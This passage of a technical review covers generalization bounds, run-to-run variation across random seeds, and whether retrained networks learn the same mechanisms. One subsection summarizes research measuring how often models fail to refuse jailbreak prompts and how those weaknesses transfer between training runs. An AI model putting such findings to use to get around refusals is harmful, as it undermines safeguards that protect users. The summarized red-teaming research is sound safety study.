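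| No noise | 0.01% | 2.3% | over 100 points |

With β = 0.03n, adding the limit to the training error gives a bound of about 21% on the average risk. This is clearly better than guessing, but a developer could get 2.3% test error by leaving out the noise and giving up the guarantee. The tightest limit in these experiments was 5.9 points, for photographs of house numbers in two classes. The training error there was 7.5% and the test error was 10.3%.

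The bound holds for any data distribution, including one with random labels. The error on new data would then be 50%, so with β = 0.03n and about the same initial loss, the average training error could hardly be below 39%. The bound avoids the obstacle that Zhang and colleagues found because noise this strong prevents the network from memorising.

Harel and colleagues also prove a version for a single run, which replaces L₀ with the largest loss that an untrained network can have. If that loss is ten times the average, β has to be about ten times smaller to give the same limit. With normally distributed initial weights, the largest loss may be infinite, so the developer would have to cap the loss or keep the weights within a fixed range.

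The guarantee does not cover ordinary SGD. SGD's noise comes from the choice of batches, so it is stronger in some directions than in others and may be absent in some. Its steps are also finite, which changes the stationary distribution in ways that are hard to calculate. The experiments also use finite steps, so strictly speaking they have the same problem.

### What two impossibility results rule out

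The bounds above either make special assumptions or contain quantities that nobody can calculate. Two mathematical results explain part of the difficulty.

Uniform convergence is the classical strategy of bounding the difference between training loss and risk for a whole set of networks at once. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) constructed a case in which this strategy fails even for the smallest set that could work, which contains only the networks that the algorithm finds on typical datasets.

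Their example is a linear classifier, which multiplies each input coordinate by a weight, adds the results and predicts the class from the sign. A few coordinates carry the label y, which is +1 or −1, and many more contain only noise. After training, the informative coordinates contribute 4y to the output. The weights on the other coordinates have stored the noise of the training examples, so they contribute about 32y on a training example but almost nothing on a new one. The classifier is therefore right on the training data and on nearly all new data. If we reverse the sign of the noise in every training example, however, the output becomes about 4y − 32y = −28y, and the classifier misclassifies every reversed example.

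The noise is symmetric, so the reversed dataset is just as likely a sample as the original. Uniform convergence can ignore a fraction δ of possible datasets, but it must ignore the same ones for every classifier. If δ is at most 1/4, the remaining datasets always include at least one dataset and its reversed copy. The bound must then cover a classifier that has almost no risk but 100% error on one of the remaining datasets, so the bound is nearly 100 percentage points even though the true gap is close to zero. Nagarajan and Kolter observed the same effect in a network with 100,000 hidden units that learned to separate points on two concentric spheres. They moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label, and the network misclassified all the moved points.

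In such cases, the result rules out any uniform bound that limits the difference in both directions, and Nagarajan and Kolter show that standard PAC-Bayes bounds also fail. The result does not rule out stability arguments, truly one-sided bounds or guarantees for networks trained with explicit regularisation such as weight decay. Bounds on a simplified network also remain possible. Setting the noise weights to zero leaves a classifier that has a very short description and agrees with the original on nearly all new inputs. A developer could bound this classifier's error and add the rate of disagreement measured on new inputs. Uniform convergence cannot include that measurement, because it uses only the training set.

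Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, considered all formulas that estimate the risk from the trained network and its training data. If an architecture can label some set of d inputs in every possible way, and there are at most d/2 training examples, then every such formula is wrong by at least about 12.5 points for at least 49% of the combinations of training algorithm and data distribution. They argue that this applies to many published bounds, including some based on compression, but acknowledge that other researchers disagree about which bounds it covers.

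A formula that also accounts for the training algorithm can do better, but only if the algorithm is not too good at learning. The main example from Gastpar and colleagues uses parity functions, which report whether the number of ones among certain input bits is odd. Two different parities disagree on exactly half of all inputs. If the training data are consistent with several parities and the network has learned one of them, its error is either 0% or 50%, and nothing in the data shows which. Any estimate is therefore wrong by at least 25 percentage points in one of the two cases. Gastpar and colleagues prove that this problem affects every algorithm that learns a suitable collection of parities, and some networks trained with SGD can learn such a collection. The noisy training of Harel and colleagues illustrates the same trade-off, since it has a guarantee for every data distribution but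 raises the training error.

These theorems concern bounds that are close to the true risk for all distributions. A bound can be valid for all distributions but tight only on some tasks, which is enough for a developer who cares about one of those tasks. Gastpar and colleagues recommend looking for bounds for particular combinations of algorithm and distribution, and the teacher assumption of Buzaglo and colleagues is one way to describe a suitable distribution. The theorems also do not apply to held-out test sets, which supply data that the formulas do not use, but a test score is available only after training.

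## Do runs that differ only in their seed behave alike?

Bounds that a developer can calculate before training are loose or need special assumptions, so developers judge the next run by earlier ones. Experiments with repeated training suggest that earlier runs are usually a good guide to the next run's average error on data like the training data, but a much worse guide to its individual answers and its behaviour on other kinds of input.

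### Accuracy on familiar data

In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan trained a CIFAR-10 image classifier 60,000 times with different seeds. Accuracy on the 10,000 test images had a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points, and the best run scored 1.4 points higher than the worst. To test whether the highest-scoring runs were really better, Jordan split the test images into two halves. The quarter of runs with the highest accuracy on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second.

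Most of the spread therefore came from the limited number of test images. Suppose that a fraction εᵢ of runs misclassifies test image i, and that a run's error on one image makes its errors on others no more or less likely. The variance of the test error across runs is then

(1/n²) · [ε₁(1 − ε₁) + … + εₙ(1 − εₙ)]

This formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and Jordan measured 0.149. Independent errors average out over a larger test set, so they hardly affect the risk. Jordan estimated that the variance of the risk was about a twentieth of the variance on the test set, which gives a standard deviation of roughly 0.03 points. A developer who trained many of these networks and kept the one with the best test score would therefore barely reduce the risk.

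Jordan found exceptions. After only four passes through the data, the standard deviation across runs on the test set was 0.56 points, while independent errors would account for 0.22. There were also real differences in risk when training was unstable, as in fine-tuning the large version of BERT, and when the test data came from a different distribution.

### Equal scores, different answers

In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) repeated the training of the smaller Pythia language models with new seeds. Counting the original models, there are ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. The seed determines the initial weights and the order of the training text. Nearly all runs of the same size had similar average accuracy on multiple-choice tests.

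Individual answers were much less similar. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between runs with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the fraction of questions on which two runs give the same answer, and p_e is the fraction expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. On two sets of science questions, it was about 0.5 at the end of training. If both runs spread their answers evenly over four options, they would agree on 25% of questions by chance, and a kappa of 0.5 would mean that they agreed on 62.5%. Agreement had been higher early in training, at about 0.7. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that all the models were then choosing the same wrong answers.

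Two of the ten runs at 410 million weights were outliers. Their training loss jumped suddenly, and their accuracy fell well below that of the other eight. Statistics of their weights, such as size and spread, departed from the usual course long before their scores dropped. However, van der Wal and colleagues needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict final performance reliably, so the method would have saved little computing time. They found no outliers at the other four sizes, but ten runs per size are too few to estimate precisely how often training goes wrong.

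Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the probabilities that the same family of models assigned to the next token. They took five seeds at each size and calculated the average KL divergence between pairs of runs, using 4,662 tokens of held-out text. The divergence went through four phases:

1. Until about step 16, all models gave nearly equal probability to every token, and the divergence hardly changed.
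2. Between steps 16 and 256, the models quickly became more alike as they learned how common each token is.
3. Between steps 256 and 2,000, they moved apart as they started to use the preceding text, each in a different way.
4. After step 2,000, the larger models slowly became more alike again. The smallest ones ended training about as far apart as they had started.

The loss fell throughout training, so in the third phase the models were getting closer to the true distribution of text while moving away from each other. By the end of training, runs agreed well on frequent tokens and on function words such as "the" and "of", but less well on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare tokens, they were further apart than before training.

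Equal losses can hide such differences. Suppose one model gives the correct next token a probability of 0.9 in half of all contexts and 0.3 in the other half, and a second model does the reverse. Both have an average loss of 0.65 nats, so a bound on the average loss cannot distinguish them, even though their predictions differ in every context.

### Behaviour outside the training distribution

The differences can be much larger on unfamiliar inputs. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All runs started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the initial weights of a small added classifier and the order of the training examples. On new examples of the same kind, accuracy was between 83.6% and 84.8% in every run.

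McCoy and colleagues then used sentences designed to expose shortcuts, such as assuming that a sentence follows from any other sentence that contains all its words. For example, "the lawyer visited the doctor" does not follow from "the doctor visited the lawyer". On such subject-object swaps, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% across runs, a variation that was not visible in the ordinary test score. Guessing would give 50%.

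In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named this problem. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many networks that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution but behave differently elsewhere. For example, they found that runs with nearly the same accuracy could differ in measures of social bias. Biderman and colleagues point out that researchers who average over seeds implicitly treat such differences as noise.

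An average is especially misleading if runs either learn an ability or miss it. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, with 200 seeds for each size of network. At many sizes the results had two peaks, one for runs that could add the longer numbers and one for runs that could not. As networks grew, the most common result jumped from failure to success, while the fraction of successful runs mostly rose gradually. Someone who trained only one network of each size could mistake this gradual rise for a sharp threshold.

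Two-peaked results also appeared in a grammar task, where networks learned to turn statements into questions. The training examples fit both the correct English rule, which depends on sentence structure, and a simpler rule based on word order. When six-layer networks were trained on a suitable mix of sentences, most of the 80 runs scored 100% on sentences that distinguish the rules, but some scored 0%. Three-layer networks mostly scored around 70%, because they had not learned either rule consistently.

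Zhao and colleagues tested a larger language model, the public Qwen2.5 with half a billion weights. They randomly reset its last attention layer and output layer in 80 different ways and resumed training from each. When multiple-choice questions made up 10% of the training data, some runs never learned to answer in the required format and scored close to 0%, while the others scored at least 25%, the level of guessing. With a 1.5-billion-weight version, all 80 runs scored about 25% or higher. These runs shared most of their pretrained weights, so fully independent runs might vary differently.

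The runs still split into two groups when Zhao and colleagues measured the loss on the questions instead of scoring each answer as right or wrong, which could have created an artificial divide. The distribution of ordinary training loss across runs had only one peak, so it did not reveal the two groups. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that abilities also appear suddenly and at random as the PolyPythias models train, when a model learns certain attention patterns.

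### Refusals after safety training

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and this behaviour varies between runs too. In the most extreme case in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, a one-billion-weight Llama model had a harmfulness score of 0.73 or 0.82 after fine-tuning on the same harmless data, depending on the seed.

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, separated the effect of pretraining, in which a model learns from a large body of text, from that of later safety training. They started with 75 one-billion-weight models, pretrained with three seeds on each of 25 versions of the training text. Each model went through the same safety training twice, with different seeds, which gave 150 models. They then ran each model 20 times on each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts, which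 wrap a harmful request in text meant to get around refusals, and recorded how often it failed to refuse.

They then calculated how closely these rates matched, prompt by prompt, for pairs of models, correcting for the randomness of the responses.

| What the two models have in common | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| Same pretraining seed and text, but separate runs | 0.844 |
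| Same pretraining text, different seeds | 0.811 |
| Neither text nor seed | 0.779 |

Changing the pretraining seed reduced the correlation by 0.173, and changing the text as well reduced it by only another 0.032. Even repeating a run with its original seed produced a model with noticeably different weaknesses, because small differences in the hardware's arithmetic remained. The figure for repeated runs comes from only one version of the text, for which different seeds gave a correlation of 0.814.

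A correlation of 0.811 is still high, partly because all the models refused the plainest requests and complied with the strongest jailbreaks. The prompts that worked best on one model worked only about 7% less often on a model from another pretraining run with the same text. The ranking of attack methods was less stable. The same method was most successful on both models in 67% of pairs from the same pretraining run, but in only 27% of pairs from different runs on the same text.

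The training text had more influence on how often a model failed overall. It accounted for about 49% of the variance between models, while the pretraining run accounted for 32% and the safety-training seed for 19%, all with wide margins of error. Even so, testing one model from each of two versions of the text ranked the versions wrongly in 23.4% of cases. The software that classified the responses missed many refusals, which inflated the failure rates. But when two of the researchers classified 1,200 responses from four models by hand, models from the same pretraining run again matched more closely. Chang and colleagues found the same pattern in smaller models but did not test any with more than a billion weights.

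Differences between runs are separate from the randomness in a single model's responses. Sampling temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that models switched between refusing and complying at a rate of 19.4% at a temperature of 1 and 7.8% at a temperature of 0. An evaluator can measure this randomness by asking the same model again, but has to train another model to measure variation between runs.

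### Estimating error from disagreement

Variation between runs can also be used to estimate error without labels. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, trained pairs of image classifiers on the same data with different seeds and counted how often their answers differed on new images. If two networks each have error ε, their disagreement can range from 0, if they make identical mistakes, to 2ε, if they never err on the same image. In practice it was close to ε. For networks trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images with different initial weights, the average error was 33.7% and the average disagreement was 30.7%.

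Jiang and colleagues proved that the two averages are equal if the runs are calibrated as a group. Calibration here means that, among the images that a fraction q of runs label "cat", a fraction q are cats, and that the same holds for every other label and every value of q.

The proof is short for two classes, A and B. Take all inputs that a fraction q of runs assign to A. Two randomly chosen runs disagree on such an input if one answers A and the other B, which has probability

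q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q)

By calibration, the correct labels behave statistically like the answers of one more run. A fraction q of these inputs belong to A, and a fraction 1 − q of runs get them wrong. The remaining fraction 1 − q belong to B, and a fraction q of runs get those wrong. The average error is therefore also q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q. This holds for every q, so it holds for all inputs together.

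Calibration also explains the size of the fluctuations in Jordan's experiment. With two classes, each image contributes εᵢ(1 − εᵢ) to the variance formula, and this is half the rate at which two runs disagree on that image. If errors are independent and disagreement equals the average error R, the variance of the test error is about R/(2n). For an error of 6% and 10,000 test images, this gives a standard deviation of 0.17 points. The formula does not apply exactly to CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, but Jordan's networks had a similar error and a standard deviation of 0.15 points.

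If calibration is imperfect, average disagreement and average error can differ by at most a measure of the calibration error. For the networks with 33.7% error, that limit was 9.8 percentage points and the actual difference was 3.0. The theorem concerns averages over all pairs of runs, and Jiang and colleagues could not fully explain why a single pair usually gave a good estimate.

*A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (Kirsch and Gal, 2022) objects that the argument is circular. A developer needs labels to check calibration on new data, and could use those labels to measure the error directly. Assuming that calibration carries over from earlier data is risky. For a group of 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10, calibration got worse as Kirsch and Gal included images on which the networks disagreed more. It was also worse on a related dataset with images from another source.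 Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs prior knowledge of calibration, but they think it is reasonable to assume calibration for data from the training distribution.

Even this assumption seems to fail for the fine-tuned BERT models. Their error on ordinary test examples was about 16%, but two runs disagreed on only 6.9% of examples on average, so disagreement would have underestimated the error by more than half. All 100 runs were wrong on 526 of the 9,815 examples. Some of those examples are probably mislabeled, but in a calibrated group a label that no run chooses would never be correct. The shared pretrained weights may have caused the runs to make the same mistakes. Sharing pretrained weights does not always have this effect, since Jiang and colleagues found that disagreement was often close to error for pretrained image classifiers.

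### Which bounds does this variation threaten?

Differences between seeds do not affect theorems that hold for every network, because these theorems do not assume that networks resemble each other. If two runs have the same code length and training loss, the Occam bound gives them the same certificate even if their individual answers differ. Guarantees based on uniform stability also still hold, since they concern the average over seeds.

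This is a problem when a developer applies one run's certificate to a new run because their test scores are similar. After training the new network, the developer could instead add the rate at which it disagrees with the certified network to the certified error limit, as with compressed networks. This does not require calibration, but if the disagreement rate is about as large as the error, the new limit is about twice the true error. For the CIFAR-10 networks, the limit would be 33.7% + 30.7% = 64.4%, even if the developer knew the first network's risk exactly.

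A risk certificate may be correct for the training distribution but not cover the errors a developer cares about outside it. All 100 networks of McCoy and colleagues could have a valid certificate of 17% error on ordinary sentence pairs, although one of them got every subject–object swap wrong. A developer with labelled swaps could certify one network's error on them directly, but that figure would be a poor guide to the next run's error. A bound on the average error across runs would still be valid, but if the errors cluster around two values, there may be no run close to the average.

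## Do independently trained networks learn the same mechanisms?

Networks that give different answers to individual questions might still use similar internal mechanisms. In experiments, retrained networks are similar in broad terms, such as which kinds of components form and when. They differ much more in the number, location and weights of those components, and a proof about performance relies on these details.

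### Strong and weak universality

In their 2020 essay *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues proposed the universality hypothesis, which holds that separately trained networks learn the same features and circuits. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally, such as a curve in an image. In a passage that Trott quotes, they imagined a kind of periodic table of visual features that researchers could fill in across many networks. If the hypothesis were mostly false, researchers would instead have to study a few important models and hope that developers stopped changing them. They also allowed that only some lessons might carry over from one network to another.

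*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) distinguishes two versions of the universality hypothesis. Under strong universality, all networks trained on similar tasks learn the same features and circuits. Under weak universality, they share only underlying principles, and each network learns solutions from a common family in a way that may look random. The paper's networks, which learned to combine elements of mathematical groups, fitted the weak version because the circuits they learned and the order in which those circuits formed changed with the random seed. Stander and colleagues later found a different kind of circuit in networks trained under the same conditions, so researchers can disagree even about which family the solutions belong to.

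Whether two circuits count as the same also depends on which properties one compares, because two networks can match on one property and differ on the rest. Trott lists five: what the components do, when they form during training, where they are in the network, how they interact with other components, and which region of weight space they occupy.

### Two ways to add on a clock face

Modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, is simple enough that researchers can work out the whole algorithm a network learns for it. Three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, because the count starts again after 12. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on a version with 59 numbers. The networks usually learned to represent the numbers as points on a circle, or on several circles at once.

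Nanda and colleagues had already found networks that use what is now called the Clock algorithm. On a 12-hour face, it works like this for 10 + 3:

1. Each hour corresponds to 30°, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°.
2. The network adds the angles. The result is 390°, which is the same direction as 30°.
3. The number at 30° is 1, so the answer is 1.

Networks store points as coordinates, and adding the angles of two points requires multiplying their coordinates. A transformer's attention mechanism can do this multiplication. When Zhong and colleagues fixed the attention to a constant, the network learned another method, which they call the Pizza algorithm. It averages the two points to get their midpoint. The table shows the midpoints for four pairs that add up to 1.

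| Pair | Direction of the midpoint from the centre | Distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 15° | 0.97 |
| 10 and 3 | 15° | 0.26 |
| 6 and 7 | 195° | 0.97 |
| 4 and 9 | 195° | 0.26 |

The directions 15° and 195° are opposite, so all four midpoints lie on one line through the centre. Doubling either angle gives the direction of 1. The network therefore only has to identify the line closest to the midpoint, and the regions around these lines look like slices of pizza.

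This method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. The weakness shows up in the scores that the two algorithms give to each candidate answer c. For p numbers and a circle with frequency k, write w = 2πk/p. Then

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

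Both scores are highest for the correct answer, but Pizza's extra factor, the distance of the midpoint from the centre, weakens the signal for some pairs. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but the factor still falls to 0.027 for the worst pairs. Networks compensate by using several circles with different frequencies, since numbers that are opposite on one circle need not be opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues removed all but one circle from a Pizza network, it got 32.8% of sums right. With three circles it got 91.4% right, while a Clock network with three circles got every sum right.

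The evidence that the constant-attention network used Pizza is strong. For each isolated circle, the Pizza formula explained over 99% of the variance in the network's scores, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula. The two networks have different architectures, so the seed alone doesn't explain the contrast between them, but Zhong and colleagues report that small changes to the settings or the initial weights can also lead to a different algorithm. Some networks ran several imperfect Pizzas in parallel, and others used neither method.

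### A common template for Clock and Pizza

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that Clock and Pizza are two versions of a more abstract algorithm, which it calls the approximate Chinese remainder theorem, after an ancient result about remainders. Since 12 = 3 × 4, the remainders after dividing by 3 and by 4 are enough to identify an hour on a clock face. For example, 10 + 3 leaves a remainder of 1 in both cases. The first remainder narrows the hour to 1, 4, 7 or 10, and the second narrows it to 1, 5 or 9, so the answer is 1, the only hour on both lists.

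The number 59 is prime, so it can't be split up in this way, but a neuron can do something similar with a wave. For example, a wave that rises and falls five times over the 59 numbers is high at 0, 12, 24, 35 and 47. These numbers are almost evenly spaced, so they behave roughly like a set of numbers with the same remainder. McCracken and colleagues call such a set an approximate coset. Neurons with other frequencies give high scores to other sets, and the correct answer is the one that scores well at every frequency.

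They also calculated how many frequencies are enough. Suppose that a network uses m frequencies chosen at random and gives candidate c the score

h(c) = Σ cos(2πf(c − a − b)/n), summed over its frequencies f

The correct answer then scores m. With probability at least ρ, it beats every wrong answer by more than δm if

m > [2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)] / [ln(π/δ) − 1]

For n = 59, ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, the right-hand side is 4.65, so five random frequencies are enough for a lead of more than 0.5 with at least 90% probability. The required number grows only with the logarithm of n. This agrees with experiments, in which networks that learn their own representation of the inputs typically use three to seven frequencies.

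The theorem comes close to a run-level claim about a mechanism. If each run picked five frequencies uniformly at random, at least 90% of runs would have a lead above 0.5. A run that picked the frequencies 1 to 5 would be an exception, with a lead of at most 0.31. But training doesn't pick frequencies uniformly. With 66 numbers, the networks of McCracken and colleagues learned frequencies that correspond to exact remainders more often than others. The score h is also a sum of Clock formulas, so it leaves out the factor that weakens Pizza's signal.

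The frequencies are an example of weak universality without strong universality. For 59 numbers there are 29 possible frequencies and 118,755 ways to choose five of them. If the five were selected at random in each run, two runs would almost never have the same set, even though both would follow the same template.

To test the template, McCracken and colleagues trained networks with one to four layers under many settings. They could usually replace the neurons with fitted waves without reducing accuracy, although the later layers of transformers needed more complicated waves. They could not explain why the simplest one-layer networks learn all the available frequencies while other networks learn only a few. They compare their abstract algorithm to a standard graph search method, which programmers can implement with different data structures, producing very different machine code. A proof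 about a particular network has to deal with something more like the machine code.

### Attention heads in retrained language models

Nobody has a complete description of how a language model works, so researchers compare parts of models, often attention heads. A transformer has several heads in each layer. For each token, a head assigns weights to that token and the earlier ones, then uses these weights to combine information from them.

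*The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) examines ten runs of Pythia-160m, which has 144 attention heads. One task was to identify an indirect object, as in "After Anna and Ben had lunch, Ben gave the bill to", where the model should continue with "Anna". All ten runs were 91% to 99% accurate. A single head was enough to carry the answer in two runs. Four runs needed two heads and three runs needed three. In the remaining run, the smallest set the search found had five heads. The best single head carried the answer on 99.4% of prompts in one run but 23.6% in another.

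The study checked all 10,296 pairs of heads, so no pair was enough in the runs that needed more than two heads. Checking all sets of five would mean testing about 481 million combinations, and the run with five heads may have a smaller set that nobody found. For two other tasks, subject–verb agreement and the gender of pronouns, the search found sets of two to four heads. For induction, which means continuing a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, it found no set with fewer than twelve.

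Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, compared heads without choosing a task. They used 26 configurations, which differed in the number of layers and heads, the optimiser, and whether the network had other layers between the attention layers. They trained each of the 24 smaller configurations 50 times and the two largest, with 124 million weights, five times each. For a head h in one run, they defined stability as

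S(h) = average over the other runs of max over h′ of sim(h, h′)

Here h′ ranges over the heads in the same layer of the other run, and sim(h, h′) is the cosine similarity between the two heads' attention weights, averaged over 100 prompts. The similarity is 1 if the heads distribute their attention in the same proportions. Taking the best match accounts for the arbitrary order of heads within a layer.

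In a network with eight layers of eight heads, average stability fell from 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth. Other deep configurations also had their least stable heads around the middle layers. Letting heads match across layers raised the scores only slightly. Even unrelated heads agree on the first token, which can only attend to itself, so a score of 0.70 does not mean that 70% of the heads reappear. If one head always attends to the current token and another to the previous one, their similarity is 0.2 on a five-token prompt and 0.02 on a 50-token prompt. This may partly explain why Bali and colleagues found lower stability on longer prompts.

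Layers with larger query weights, which help determine where a head attends, tended to be less stable. Bali and colleagues therefore retrained the networks with AdamW, a version of the Adam optimiser that shrinks the weights slightly at each step. Heads became clearly more stable in the deeper networks and in those with only attention layers, while the models' ability to predict text hardly changed. Developers may be able to make mechanisms more repeatable by changing the training procedure. However, Bali and colleagues did not test many other settings, and their measure compares where heads attend but not what information they pass on.

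Trott found that heads that attend to the previous token were more consistent across training runs in when they appeared than in which layer they occupied. The study covered nine seeds of Pythia at each of four sizes. In all the models, these heads appeared after about 1,000 training steps. The curves showing the strongest such attention over time had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same size, although a high correlation is easier to get for curves that all rise once and then level off. In the smallest models, the layer was usually either the third or the fourth. Trott measured only attention and did not test whether the heads had the same function in each model.

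In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) did test the function of another kind of head. In the smallest Pythia model, some heads attend from an ambiguous word such as "lamb" to a word that clarifies its meaning, such as "marinated". Switching off these heads made the model worse at telling meanings apart. They used all seeds of this model when they repeated their analysis of how the heads develop, but only the original release for their main tests.

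Comparing all the heads of a network at once can make seeds look more alike. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer model with 3 million weights from four seeds. For each head and each token in its context, they estimated whether the head helps or hinders the prediction of that token. They then plotted the tokens in two dimensions, placing those with similar patterns across the 16 heads close together. Groups such as word beginnings, numbers and repeated sequences ended up in similar places for all four seeds. However, the comparison was visual, and in the seed they studied most closely, a single direction accounted for 95% of the variation. That direction mainly reflects how much the heads help or hinder the prediction of a token on average, so similar plots don't imply that individual heads match.

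### Do seeds differ only by a rotation?

The layers of a transformer pass information through the residual stream, a list of numbers for each token that every layer reads and adds to. Bali and colleagues found that the residual stream was more similar between runs than the attention heads were. However, they used a different measure for the residual stream, centred kernel alignment, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable. Centred kernel alignment also ignores rotations, so two networks can get a perfect score even if all their individual numbers differ.

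*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) proposes that networks trained from different seeds differ mainly by a rotation. Two networks may record the same information about each token along different axes, just as one map of a town can have north at the top and another east, with the same distances between buildings.

McCann tested this on small transformers (104,448 weights) trained to track nested brackets, and on nine seeds of Pythia-70m. Let A₀ and A₁ hold two networks' residual-stream values for the same tokens, with one row per token and the average subtracted. A standard formula gives the rotation R (possibly including a reflection) that makes A₁R as close as possible to A₀. In Pythia, the fitted rotations were statistically indistinguishable from random ones, so the networks had no preferred axes in common.

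McCann used sparse autoencoders to test whether the rotated networks shared features. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that represents activations as combinations of a few features from a long list. Its encoder computes which features are active, and its decoder adds up their directions to rebuild the activations. When McCann applied an autoencoder trained on one Pythia run to another run, its reconstructions in the later layers were less accurate than predicting the average activation. After rotation, the reconstructions explained 85% to 99% of the variance.

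These reconstructions are weaker evidence for shared features than they seem. In the bracket networks, the same kind of autoencoder explained 94% to 98% of the variance in random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations. A good reconstruction may therefore show only that the rotation aligned the directions in which the activations vary most. A more direct test is whether a feature is active on the same tokens in both networks. In Pythia, rotation raised the average correlation from almost zero to between 0.25 and 0.44, depending on the layer, where a perfect match would be 1.

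Another of McCann's results is hard to reconcile with random rotations. When McCann trained a separate autoencoder on each Pythia run, the autoencoders' decoder directions matched closely, with an average cosine similarity above 0.9 in the middle layers. Pythia-70m's residual stream has 512 dimensions, and the best match for a random direction among 4,096 others would usually have a similarity below 0.2. One possible explanation is that the autoencoders started from the same random weights and their decoders stayed close to them, in which case we would learn little about the networks from the match.

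In the bracket networks, different seeds produced nearly identical outputs, but their weights differed greatly even under the best alignment McCann could find. McCann also used one network to predict how much each of ten components would matter in another, and the predicted and measured effects correlated at only 0.52 to 0.69. These networks shared fixed input and output weights, which should have made them easier to match. McCann did not test the rotation hypothesis on any model with more than about 70 million weights.

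### The method has a seed too

Researchers usually train autoencoders from random initial weights, so the results can vary even when the network under study stays the same. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same activations of the same model, changing only the autoencoder's seed. For one layer of Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features per autoencoder, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. They conclude that the features an autoencoder finds are a useful description of the activations, but not a complete list of what the model uses.

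*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) found that when an autoencoder had more features, a smaller share of them had a match under another seed. The share was 91.8% with 512 features, 87.0% with 4,096 and 54.5% with 32,768. Having more features probably gives an autoencoder more ways to divide up the same information.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the features that reappear carry most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and predict the next token. The unstable features individually have little effect and mostly respond to rare details of spelling or formatting. As a group, though, they lie in a part of the activation space that does reappear. Two people can describe the same flat surface with different pairs of axes, and some of the disagreement between autoencoders seems to be of this kind.

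All three studies vary the method's random seed, so they don't measure how much networks differ, but they provide a baseline that comparisons between networks need. If two autoencoders trained on the same network share 30% of their features, and two trained on different networks share 28%, the method could account for nearly all the disagreement.

The same problem affects methods that decompose weights instead of activations. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weight matrices of a four-layer language model into many simple pieces, each of which reads one direction and writes another. They looked for pieces that they could remove in any combination when those pieces aren't needed for an input. They then decomposed the same model again with another seed, found the closest match for each piece and averaged the cosine similarities.

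| Decomposition of the same network | Average similarity between method seeds |
|---|---|
| Weight pieces, directions written | 0.48 |
| Weight pieces, directions read | 0.52 |
| Weight pieces before training | 0.13 |
| Transcoders trained to match each layer | 0.81 |
| Transcoders trained to match the final output | 0.44 |

Transcoders are related to autoencoders but imitate what a layer does to its input. Their consistency depended heavily on the training objective, so a high consistency score may partly reflect how tightly the objective constrains the answer. Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that a network has only one correct decomposition. They think it matters more that the pieces reflect the network's actual computation than that every seed gives the same ones.

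Decompositions may be more repeatable when they target a narrower task. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) decomposed only the parts of the same four-layer model that process two lines of Python code, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as". When they ran the method with two different seeds, the resulting pieces agreed strongly, especially in the directions they read. When they decomposed the model separately for each line, they found strong matches for 69 of the 77 pieces from the joint decomposition. They warn that the method may overlook a mechanism if the network has a backup that does the same job. They also studied only one training run of this model, so another run might complete the same lines of code with different pieces.

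### Which differences matter for a proof?

Some differences between runs are harmless because they don't affect what the network computes. The order of the heads within a layer is one example, and an exact rotation of the residual stream is another. Suppose that one component writes to the residual stream with a matrix W₁ and a later one reads from it with a matrix W₂. In a rotated copy of the network, these matrices become W₁R and RᵀW₂, where Rᵀ is the reverse rotation. Their product is

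W₁R · RᵀW₂ = W₁W₂

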